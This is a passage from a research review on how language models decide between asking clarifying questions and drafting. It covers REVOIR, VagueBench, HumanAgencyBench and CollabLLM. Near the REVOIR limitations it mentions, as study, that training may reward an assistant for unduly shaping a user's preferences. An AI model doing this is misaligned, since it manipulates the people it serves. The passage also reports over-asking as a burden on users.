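Asking questions does not reliably help when models do it badly. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to find out a simulated user's preferences before answering questions in mathematics, science and social reasoning. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and task, the answers suited the user less well than generic ones. The models could ask up to five questions but averaged fewer than 1.5. Asking more questions was associated with better results overall, but when the researchers made the models ask a set number, asking more helped on social tasks and hurt on mathematical and scientific ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

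The subject of the interview matters too. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults answered a model's questions about themselves for an hour and then responded to 25 dilemmas. Follow-up questions tailored to their answers helped a model infer their personality but not predict their decisions. This is consistent with GATE, whose interviews covered the same subject as the test. The result suggests that a model should ask the author about the essay she is writing instead of about her character.

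An experiment with 180 people raises a more basic problem with judging questions by how users feel. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

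Participants were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that they had been asked about. For example, a plan might respect someone's wish to have the lock professionally installed but miss the one-week deadline. The recommendations reflected people's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalised reply. Either way, an author who has just told a model about her uncle may read the draft less critically, even though her reaction to it is how she would discover that the ending is wrong.

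### From yes-or-no decisions to drafts

Some of this evidence should apply to writing. An interview is a good way to find unstated details such as the restaurant. But a five-minute interview is easier to justify when it will guide many recommendations than when it will guide one essay, because the author could read a 900-word draft in about the same time.

The ending is different because she has no answer to give. Among the GATE methods, inventing examples for her to judge comes closest to what she needs. The email results give some reason to prefer it here, because people who stated the wrong rule could still recognise an acceptable address. But participants could judge each address by itself with a yes or no, while the author's opinion of an ending might depend on which version of the final scene came before it, or she might like the ending's restraint and dislike its last sentence.

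Research on images has the same limitation. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), image generators that asked questions scored at least twice as high as standard ones on an automatic measure of how well the result matched the request. In a separate study, at least 90% of people found the questions and an editable display of the system's guesses helpful. But the automatic test used a simulated user whose target picture was set at the start and stayed the same whatever the generator produced.

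Methods that track hypotheses can make it harder to follow a change of mind. Choudhury and colleagues discard any hypothesis that conflicts with an earlier answer, which works in Twenty Questions because the secret animal stays the same throughout the game. If the author says early on that the essay is about her own lesson and later realises that it is about her uncle's shame, this rule would already have discarded the correct interpretation.

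## Deciding whether to ask or to draft: the REVOIR method

Information gain can show which question would narrow the possibilities most, but not whether the author should have to answer it before the model starts writing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed making such choices by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under this proposal, an assistant compares the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing, and takes the option with the highest.

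His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected utility of opening the calendar without asking was

p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

and he calculated the other options in the same way. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants help, and better than acting when they don't. LookOut therefore did nothing when p was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. The cut-off points can move with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance to someone who is concentrating, so an assistant should be surer before opening one.

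LookOut had only one goal to infer, whereas an author's request can have several meanings, each requiring a different draft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to ambiguous requests. Its method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong draft.

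### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the result is expected to be if the model gets an answer first, compared with acting now. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) lists several recent attempts to apply it to language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a simple form:

value of a question = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now)

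The model asks only if this is more than the question costs the user in time and effort.

An answer can be informative and still be worth nothing by this measure. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of choosing the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. The current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so there is no point in asking about it. The price of maltose does change the blend. Similarly, in the essay, any answer to "What year did your uncle fire you?" would tell the model something new but might hardly change the draft.

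Models make this distinction poorly without help. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which a person or a simulated user knew facts missing from the model's records. They used optimisation software to identify which facts changed the best plan, and added similar-sounding facts that did not. Four models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't.

The value of a question also depends on the stakes. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, models earned 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a patient, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the patient. On these tasks and two others, choosing flights and shopping online, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it used only closed questions and treated the model's action as final, whereas REVOIR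 can use open questions and take later corrections into account.

### A game with a shared goal

REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game, an idea that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced for people and robots. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

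In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, but the robot might conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. Fifty of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less to her than two staples, because the robot can then infer that she has no strong preference. Similarly, an author might fix one sentence faster herself, but explaining what is wrong with it could improve the rest of the draft.

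Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt this game to conversation. The user makes a request, and the assistant either asks a question or acts on its best interpretation, for instance by writing an answer. The shared reward is how well the final result fits the user's intent, minus the burden on the user of reading, replying and dealing with wrong results. In one version, the assistant's first answer ends the conversation, while in the other the user can accept or correct it.

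REVOIR plans only one exchange ahead, because finding the best strategy for the whole game would require planning for everything either player might say, which is not feasible. It also assumes a fixed model of how users reply, so it does not account for an author who might change her replies to teach it.

### How REVOIR chooses

In the version for answering ambiguous questions, a language model does the following before each turn:

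1. It proposes five hypotheses about the user's intent, each of which should call for a different answer.
2. It rates each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation, then scales the ratings into weights that add up to 1. The researchers use ratings because the probabilities a language model assigns to a text can shift with irrelevant features, such as typos or length.
3. It writes the answer it would give now and scores that answer against each hypothesis. The weighted average is the expected reward for acting immediately.
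4. It proposes five questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each hypothesis, which makes 25 replies. After each reply, it updates its hypotheses, writes a new answer and scores it.
5. If the user can make corrections, it simulates the correction that a user with each intent would give to its current answer, then scores the answer it would write next.
6. It subtracts the costs, picks the best question, and asks it if that is worth more than acting.

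The rule is to ask if V(ask) > V(act), where

V(act) = R(now) + P × [R(after correction) − C(correction)]

V(ask) = V(act, after the answer) − C(question) − C(answer)

R is the expected reward from the draft, C is a cost to the user, and P is the probability of a correction. Values that depend on the user's reply are averages over the simulated replies. If the draft is final, P is zero and V(act) equals R(now). If the user can make corrections, a rejected draft has zero reward, because only the final result counts. REVOIR estimates P as 1 minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, so P is higher when REVOIR is less certain.

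In this version, a message's cost depends on its length. The cost is zero up to a word budget, then rises to 1 at twice the budget. In the main experiments, the budget was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user.

### A worked example: "Make the ending stronger"

Suppose the essay's author reads a new draft and types "Make the ending stronger". The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to her meaning darker and 0.3 to her meaning more hopeful. For illustration, say a draft with the right kind of ending is worth 1, a draft with the wrong kind is worth 0.2, and asking a question subtracts 0.1, including the effort of her reply.

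If she has to submit the next draft as it is, then

V(act) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

V(ask) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

so the model should ask whether she means darker or more hopeful. Her answer raises the expected value of the draft by 0.24, which is also the break-even cost. If a question cost her more than that, the model should write the darker ending and take the risk.

Now suppose she has time to correct a wrong draft, at a cost of 0.15:

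V(act) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.955

Asking is still worth 0.90, so the model should draft first. She would have to answer a question every time but correct a draft only three times in ten, so corrections carry an average penalty of 0.045. Asking is better only if a question's penalty is smaller than that. Drafting first remains better until the penalty for a correction exceeds 0.33, over three times the penalty for a question.

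REVOIR's code would give drafting an even higher value. To save computation, it does not check which drafts the user would reject, and it assumes that a rejected draft would score close to zero anyway. Here the wrong ending scores 0.2, so the code would give 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 1.015, which is more than a perfect draft is worth. This error would make the model too ready to draft, and it matters more for an essay than for a factual question because most of an essay can be good even if the ending is wrong.

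The calculation for asking assumes that the author's answer makes clear which ending she means. If she can't say, asking still subtracts 0.1 and the model gains no information, so asking before a final draft is worth only 0.76 − 0.1 = 0.66. Asking is worthwhile only when the chance that she can answer is above about 42%, because 0.42 × 0.24 ≈ 0.1. Even if she can't answer, she may be able to react to an ending she sees, which is the situation DiscoverLLM is designed for.

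The calculation for drafting assumes that a correction tells the model what to fix, but real corrections often don't. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with a planning model. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If 43% of the author's corrections led to another wrong ending, drafting would be worth

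0.7 + 0.3 × (0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.2 − 0.15) ≈ 0.85

and the model should ask after all. That is probably too pessimistic for this example, because with only two possibilities, "no, not like that" is enough to point to the hopeful ending. With five possibilities, it would leave four. The people in the study usually got a workable plan eventually. About 33% of first plans were unworkable, but only 8% were after up to two revisions.

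### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on factual questions with more than one meaning. The questions came from an expanded version of the *CondAmbigQA* dataset (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which records the unstated assumption behind each possible answer. For example, the answer to "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one meaning in mind and scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

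The paper gives the fullest results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.62 when the researchers gave it the right answer to put in its own words, so there was limited room for improvement. When the first answer was final, REVOIR scored 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the word budget, and asked 2 to 5.6 questions. ReAct, a common prompting method that has the model reason briefly before each action, scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions. REVOIR's accuracy advantage over ReAct was clearer with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini.

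When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the results changed as expected from the worked example. At each of seven word budgets, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before. At six of the seven, the total number of questions and corrections also fell, and accuracy rose slightly to 0.56–0.57. With ReAct, the model asked more questions than before, 4.5 on average, even though its prompt said it could answer sooner and rely on corrections.

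The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that aimed to maximise information gain instead of answer quality. With Llama-3.1-8B, it asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54 when its answers were final. When the user could make corrections, its best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections to reach it, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Questions that reduced the model's uncertainty about the user's meaning still scored well on information gain, even after the answer had stopped improving.

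Information gain can still be a useful guide. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used it as the reward for training a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. The agents' success rate was 3.7% higher with this help than without it, and they took only 0.3 more steps per task. The users were again simulated.

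An alternative to asking or guessing is to cover several meanings in one reply, as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did when allowed to reason for longer. Asked about Santa, it listed actors from five productions. These direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. For the essay, the model would write both endings. If the author can correct drafts, this is better than writing one ending as long as the penalty for her having to read the second is less than 0.045. A few sentences might meet that condition, but a second 900-word draft probably would not.

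### Household tasks with hidden preferences

The second experiment is more like writing, because the user has many preferences at once. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) designed eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, in a simulated house described in text. They also invented 16 people with an average of about 14 preferences each, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks before food. About five or six of these apply to any one task. A language model plays the person and answers questions, and short programs check which preferences the finished breakfast meets.

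Patel and colleagues trained a model for these tasks with Reflection-DPO. A teacher model that was given the person's preferences showed what it would do at each step. The trained model learned to copy the teacher or, when it lacked the information to do so, to ask a question that would help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same Llama-3.1-70B model, without training it, and compared the results with the published ones.

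| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asking | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other people's preferences as examples | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knowing the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than Reflection-DPO and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 59% figure is somewhat inflated because the examples in those tests included the preferences of the person the model was serving. For people not among the examples, the figure was 56%.

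The decision rule does not fully explain these results. The results in the table come from a version that estimated the probability of each preference separately. Another version, which used complete sets of preferences as its hypotheses, applied the same rule and asked a similar number of questions, but without examples it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct. A good rule for deciding whether to ask helps little if the model's list of possible intents is poor. An author's requirements for length, tone and ending might also be easier to track separately, although some will depend on each other. The household experiments did not include the information-gain version, so they do not show which measure works better.

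### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would help by running GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking their interpretation of the question.

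In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that nobody could answer as written, such as arithmetic problems with a number missing. The right response was to ask for clarification or otherwise decline to answer, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. Models trained for long reasoning did this less well than people and ordinary versions of the same models. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on. The researchers improved the models' performance by penalizing them during training for reasoning past the point where they could tell whether anything was missing.

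These were small and medium-sized open models, so the largest current ones may behave differently. Unlike a problem that can't be solved because a number is missing, an essay about a hard lesson can always be written fluently, so a model has even less to alert it that it doesn't know which lesson the author means.

### Simulated users and a single step ahead

Both experiments tested REVOIR with simulated users, not real ones. In a small check of the question-answering test, eight sets of human judgements agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases on whether an answer was satisfactory. But people agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, which suggests that the simulated user was harder to please than a person. REVOIR coped well when the researchers made the simulated user inattentive, so that it brushed off one question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess."

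REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, so it can stop asking questions too soon. Suppose it again considers four equally likely events behind "a personal essay about a hard lesson", and a draft about the right event scores 1 while any other scores 0.2. Drafting now has an expected score of 0.4. Asking whether the event happened at work would raise this to 0.6, and a second question would raise it to 1. If each question subtracts 0.25, asking only the first leaves 0.35, which is worse than drafting now, but asking both leaves 0.5, which is better. REVOIR compares only the first question with drafting, so it would start writing. It also cannot fully mix questions with partial work. In the household experiment, it had to ask everything before it started on breakfast, but an author may be able to answer a question about the ending only after she has read the opening.

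Neither experiment involved creative work, where the scores are harder to estimate. A model can check whether an answer names the right actor or whether the milk is non-dairy. To apply REVOIR to the essay, a model would have to predict how much the author would like an ending it had not yet written, and model judges are poor at rating stories even when they have the full text. A word count is also a simplified measure of the burden on the author, because it leaves out the effect of interrupting them in the middle of a paragraph. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that methods of this kind predict that timing matters but do not measure how much.

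REVOIR also assumes that the user's intent stays the same throughout the conversation, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in the original assistance game. The weights on its hypotheses change only as it learns more about that fixed intent. In the question-answering experiment, it lowers the weight of any hypothesis that conflicts with something the user said earlier, whereas some information-gain methods delete the hypothesis altogether. Even so, REVOIR still treats a change of mind as inconsistent evidence.

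*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the person's preference change between rounds, but it fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the game begins. The assistant's actions therefore can't affect what the person comes to want, whereas reading a draft can change what an author wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve when it can influence them, and warns that existing training methods may reward undue influence. REVOIR can't represent such influence. If reading a dark ending persuades the author that she prefers dark endings, REVOIR will treat her approval as evidence that she wanted one all along.

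## The companies' rules on clarifying questions and how often models ask

REVOIR calculates the value of each question separately. OpenAI, whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people, also needs general rules, and it publishes them in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 edition included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

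OpenAI made its rule on clarifying questions a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document. According to the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. An author who writes "something rough is fine, I have ten minutes" presumably overrides the one about questions.

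### An essay and a cluttered desktop

The same edition warns that a model might misunderstand the request "clean up my desktop" and delete all the files. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". It also wants the model to take extra care before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

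The request for "a personal essay about a hard lesson" requires the model to assume at least as much as the request to tidy the desktop. But a wrong draft takes the author a few minutes to read and does her no other harm, while a wrong deletion may be permanent. Taken together, OpenAI's rules suggest that the model should check before it deletes anything, but could reasonably write the essay and state what it assumed.

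Stating assumptions helps only with those the model identifies. If it wrote "I've assumed this is about a failed business," the author would probably mention her uncle's restaurant. The model is less likely to mention assuming an uplifting ending, because such essays tend to end that way.

Under OpenAI's rules, a later message replaces an earlier one from the same person if it contradicts or overrides the earlier message or makes it irrelevant. If the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. This is sensible for most conversations, but it could lead the model to keep following the original request after the essay's author drifts from her own lesson to her uncle's shame, because she never withdraws that request. The model's own messages carry no authority, though, so its paragraph on resilience does not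 become a requirement just because she hasn't yet objected to it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and argued that models need to understand what people want in situations the instructions don't address. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand a person's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style could depend more on the user's preferences.

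With fewer fixed defaults, the model has to infer more. That could suit an author with unusual taste, but the study of 50 users' conversations described earlier found that models often draw overly general conclusions about people from past chats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and it acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

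### VagueBench

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information. The models they ran on these requests asked clarifying questions about fewer than 11% of the incomplete ones. This study comes closer to everyday use than the others here, although it does not show how often the commercial assistant itself had asked.

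The researchers also built VagueBench, a more controlled test. They began with over 100,000 requests to the assistant, kept 4,930 that were detailed enough to take apart, and used language models to write two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version drops the word "summarize", and the second is just "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the original information and the second keeps 19%. The test set contains 250 of the original requests and both vaguer versions of each.

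The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model asked a question before answering. For complete requests, Zhang and colleagues reported results only for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and their modified versions of it.

| Model | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – |
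| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

For comparison, two graduate students judged whether 100 of the vague requests each called for a question. Both said yes for at least 96% of the requests with an unclear goal and for all of those that also lacked details. However, the researchers had shown them the complete request alongside the vague one. Someone who can see that the person wanted a private room for a business dinner at about $120 a head will naturally think that "Palo Alto Japanese food" leaves too much out, but the model sees only those four words. The students also didn't have to answer any questions themselves, so their figures are a poor estimate of how often a person would ask, or would want to be asked.

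Prompting made the model ask questions much more often, but did not make it better at telling when something was missing. Zhang and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that the model could already ask questions but wasn't using that ability. However, the prompted model asked questions in response to 42.8% of complete requests, which is within the range for vague ones.

Training did teach that distinction. The researchers' method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance. At each point in a conversation, another model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each useful question then receives a score:

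score = average outcome of the conversations that follow + α × number of new details uncovered

outcome = quality of the final answer − λ × number of questions asked

where α and λ are weights, and the number of new details counts only up to a cap. Training makes the model favour the questions that score above average for that point in the conversation. When the researchers removed the first term, the model went for questions with an immediate payoff and its final answers got worse.

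It is harder to tell how much the questions improved the answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the person's full request without adding unsupported assumptions. Training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 on those with an unclear goal. But it also raised the score on complete requests from 0.58 to 0.74, though the model seldom asked questions about those. Something besides asking may therefore account for about half of the gain on the vaguest requests and all of the gain on those with an unclear goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 on requests with an unclear goal, though it asked questions on fewer than one in ten of them.

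The trained model's habit of asking carried over only partly to other material. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, many with several valid answers, it asked for clarification on about 16% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1%. Only 4.4% of the original requests in VagueBench were for creating or generating something, so the results are weak evidence about essays in particular.

### Models that detect ambiguity and answer anyway

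Models may ask so rarely because they don't notice when a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. Ten models first answered the questions. Separately, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

GPT-4.1 labeled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when answering them, it asked for clarification on only 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about 4.9% of them, the highest rate of any model, but it asked about the clear questions slightly more often.

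The models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, 52% of them for GPT-4.1 and 62% for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification each time it labeled a question ambiguous, it would have interrupted about half the people who asked clear questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two groups best, though only slightly, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. These models can partly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, but not reliably enough to ask every time they flag one.

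Su and Cardie then gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Answers mostly became more accurate, and the models that had asked any clarifying questions mostly asked fewer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The researchers suspect that the supporting text led the models to treat the questions as answerable. Similarly, if an author pastes in six pages of notes about the restaurant, the model might be less likely to ask which of the events taught her the lesson, because the notes already give it plenty to write about.

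The exact rates are uncertain because the model that labelled the replies was inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, it recorded an answer in 99.5% of replies, no refusals and almost no clarifying questions, yet it labelled only 91.7% of replies as containing just an answer. The true rate of asking could therefore be several points higher, though still low. All ten models are also old now. Both this study and VagueBench attribute the reluctance to training that rewards single replies that look helpful, but neither tests that explanation.

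### Scores by developer

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some newer models ask clarifying questions much more often. The benchmark covers six ways an assistant can support a person's control over their own life, including asking clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests for advice, each missing a crucial fact. In one, a traveller with a booked hotel and a budget of $100 a day asks where to eat authentic local food but doesn't name the city.

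Another model, o3, marked the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost points for specified faults, such as 4 for questions that missed the most important unknown. The scores below are percentages of the available points, so they do not measure how often a model asked questions.

| Developer | Models tested | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 56 | 34 (Grok 3) | 78 (Grok 4) |
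| Anthropic | 8 | 28 | 0 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 67 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) |
| OpenAI | 8 | 27 | 0.4 (GPT-4o) | 81 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Google | 4 | 9 | 6 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 3 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 6 (Llama 4 Scout) |

The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. Both xAI models were from 2025, while the Anthropic and OpenAI models included several older ones that almost never asked. Differences within a company are often larger than those between companies. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 4, while GPT-5, released four months later, scored 78. No Google or Meta model scored above 11, including those released in 2025.

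The results can also depend heavily on what else the prompt says. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. In a later check, Sturgeon and colleagues ran nine models from 2026 under different system prompts, the background instructions a developer gives a model. All nine scored higher on asking clarifying questions when told to support the user's autonomy than when told to be direct and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. The difference ranged from 5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Claude Opus 4.8. The same model may therefore ask users far more questions in one product than in another.

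Differences in the requests probably help explain why GPT-5 scored 78 while GPT-5.4's rate on VagueBench was only 2–11%, though the models and the scoring also differ. Sturgeon and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to make the missing fact "extremely obvious", and nobody can recommend a restaurant without knowing the city. Most VagueBench requests can be answered in some way without the missing detail. For example, a model can list Japanese restaurants in Palo Alto without knowing the budget. The essay request is similar. VagueBench also labels each first reply as either a question or an answer, so it has no category for a reply that contains both.

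### How people handle unclear instructions

People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines about 100 typed conversations between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't touch the blocks, so the other, the builder, had to construct it from the architect's instructions.

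The researchers looked at 40 places where it was unclear what a phrase referred to, such as "the previous one" or "the red end", and found only one that was even close to the subject of a later clarifying question. Often the vagueness did no harm, as when an architect typed "that's perfect" without saying what was perfect. Other times, the builder guessed. One builder misread "the previous one", learned that it was "not the one you just placed", fixed the mistake and typed "like that?" Another guessed at "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work.

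Builders asked questions when the architect had left out part of the task. One builder, told to add blocks to form a T, asked "what color blocks?" The colour was an unstated detail that the architect could see and only had to type. About three-quarters of the conversations contained at least one clarifying question, and about as many contained a check such as "is this right?" The builders seem to have asked about facts they needed and relied on corrections for the rest.

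Language models behaved differently when Madge and colleagues put them in the builder's position. Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions about the 16 unclear references to objects in the game, while the human builders had asked none. The models never used the "like that?" check. But the researchers had told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the results do not show what they would do by default. The researchers also did not measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work.

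The builders' method also depended on small steps. A builder placed a few blocks while the architect watched, so a mistake was usually quick to fix. A model that returns a 900-word essay has done far more before anyone can correct it. The closest equivalent would be for the model to write the opening paragraph and ask whether the author had something like that in mind.

### When a low rate of asking is a fault

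A model that rarely asks may be making a reasonable choice. REVOIR gave better answers with fewer questions when the simulated user could correct its mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still want the most useful immediate answer. They also cite a 2024 post by a user who thought Claude asked too many questions when correcting code.

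On VagueBench, the trained model asks a clarifying question for about 90% of vague requests and 5% of the rest. If half of everyday requests lacked critical information in the way the benchmark's vague ones do, then at these rates the model would open nearly half of its conversations with a question. Some people would welcome this, and others would find it exhausting. Zhang and colleagues say developers should adjust how often a model asks questions to suit each application.

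Better evidence of a fault is that some models' rates hardly change with the request. Qwen3.5-27B asked about 1.6% of complete requests and 2.0% of those with most of the information removed. A model that weighed the drawbacks of asking against those of guessing would ask more often in the second case, even if it generally preferred to draft. GPT-5.4 showed some sensitivity, with its rate rising from 1.6% to 10.8% when the details were removed as well as the goal. Comparing rates is more informative than looking at a single rate, which a model can raise by asking about every request.

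Even that comparison assumes that the person has the answers. Sturgeon and colleagues specified that the user in each request should know the missing fact, and VagueBench's simulated user has a fixed list of details to reveal. VagueBench counts nothing against a question except an extra turn and, in training, a small penalty. It also treats every hidden detail as equally important, so learning the head waiter's name would count as much as identifying the restaurant.

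If a model asked the essay's author how the piece should end, she might truthfully reply "I haven't decided yet". VagueBench's simulated user sometimes gives the same reply, but only to questions that match nothing on its list, which the researchers count as wasted. Training of this kind may therefore teach a model not to ask about the ending, but it would not teach the model to show her two endings instead. VagueBench would count the two endings as an answer given too early, and would probably mark the model down for including details she never asked for.

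## Training on the outcome of whole conversations: CollabLLM

Developers usually train chatbots on scores for single replies, which puts replies that ask questions at a disadvantage. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for "a personal essay about a hard lesson". One is a complete draft, and the other asks whether the author has a particular event in mind. The rater will probably prefer the draft, because the question gives the author nothing she can use yet. The rater doesn't see whether the author's answer would have led to a much better essay two messages later.

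*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked which splitting tool to use and whether to handle errors, and said it would keep punctuation unless the user objected. A model judge that scored each reply for helpfulness preferred the first. Automatic tests gave both replies zero because the first contained faulty code and the second contained none. The second reply scored clearly higher only when the researchers included the rest of the conversation, where it led to code that passed every test.

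Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had already found that judging two turns together gave better results in question answering than judging one. CollabLLM considers more future turns and can reward any kind of reply. For example, a reply that offers two alternative endings could be rewarded as highly as a question if it led to a better essay.

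### How CollabLLM scores a reply

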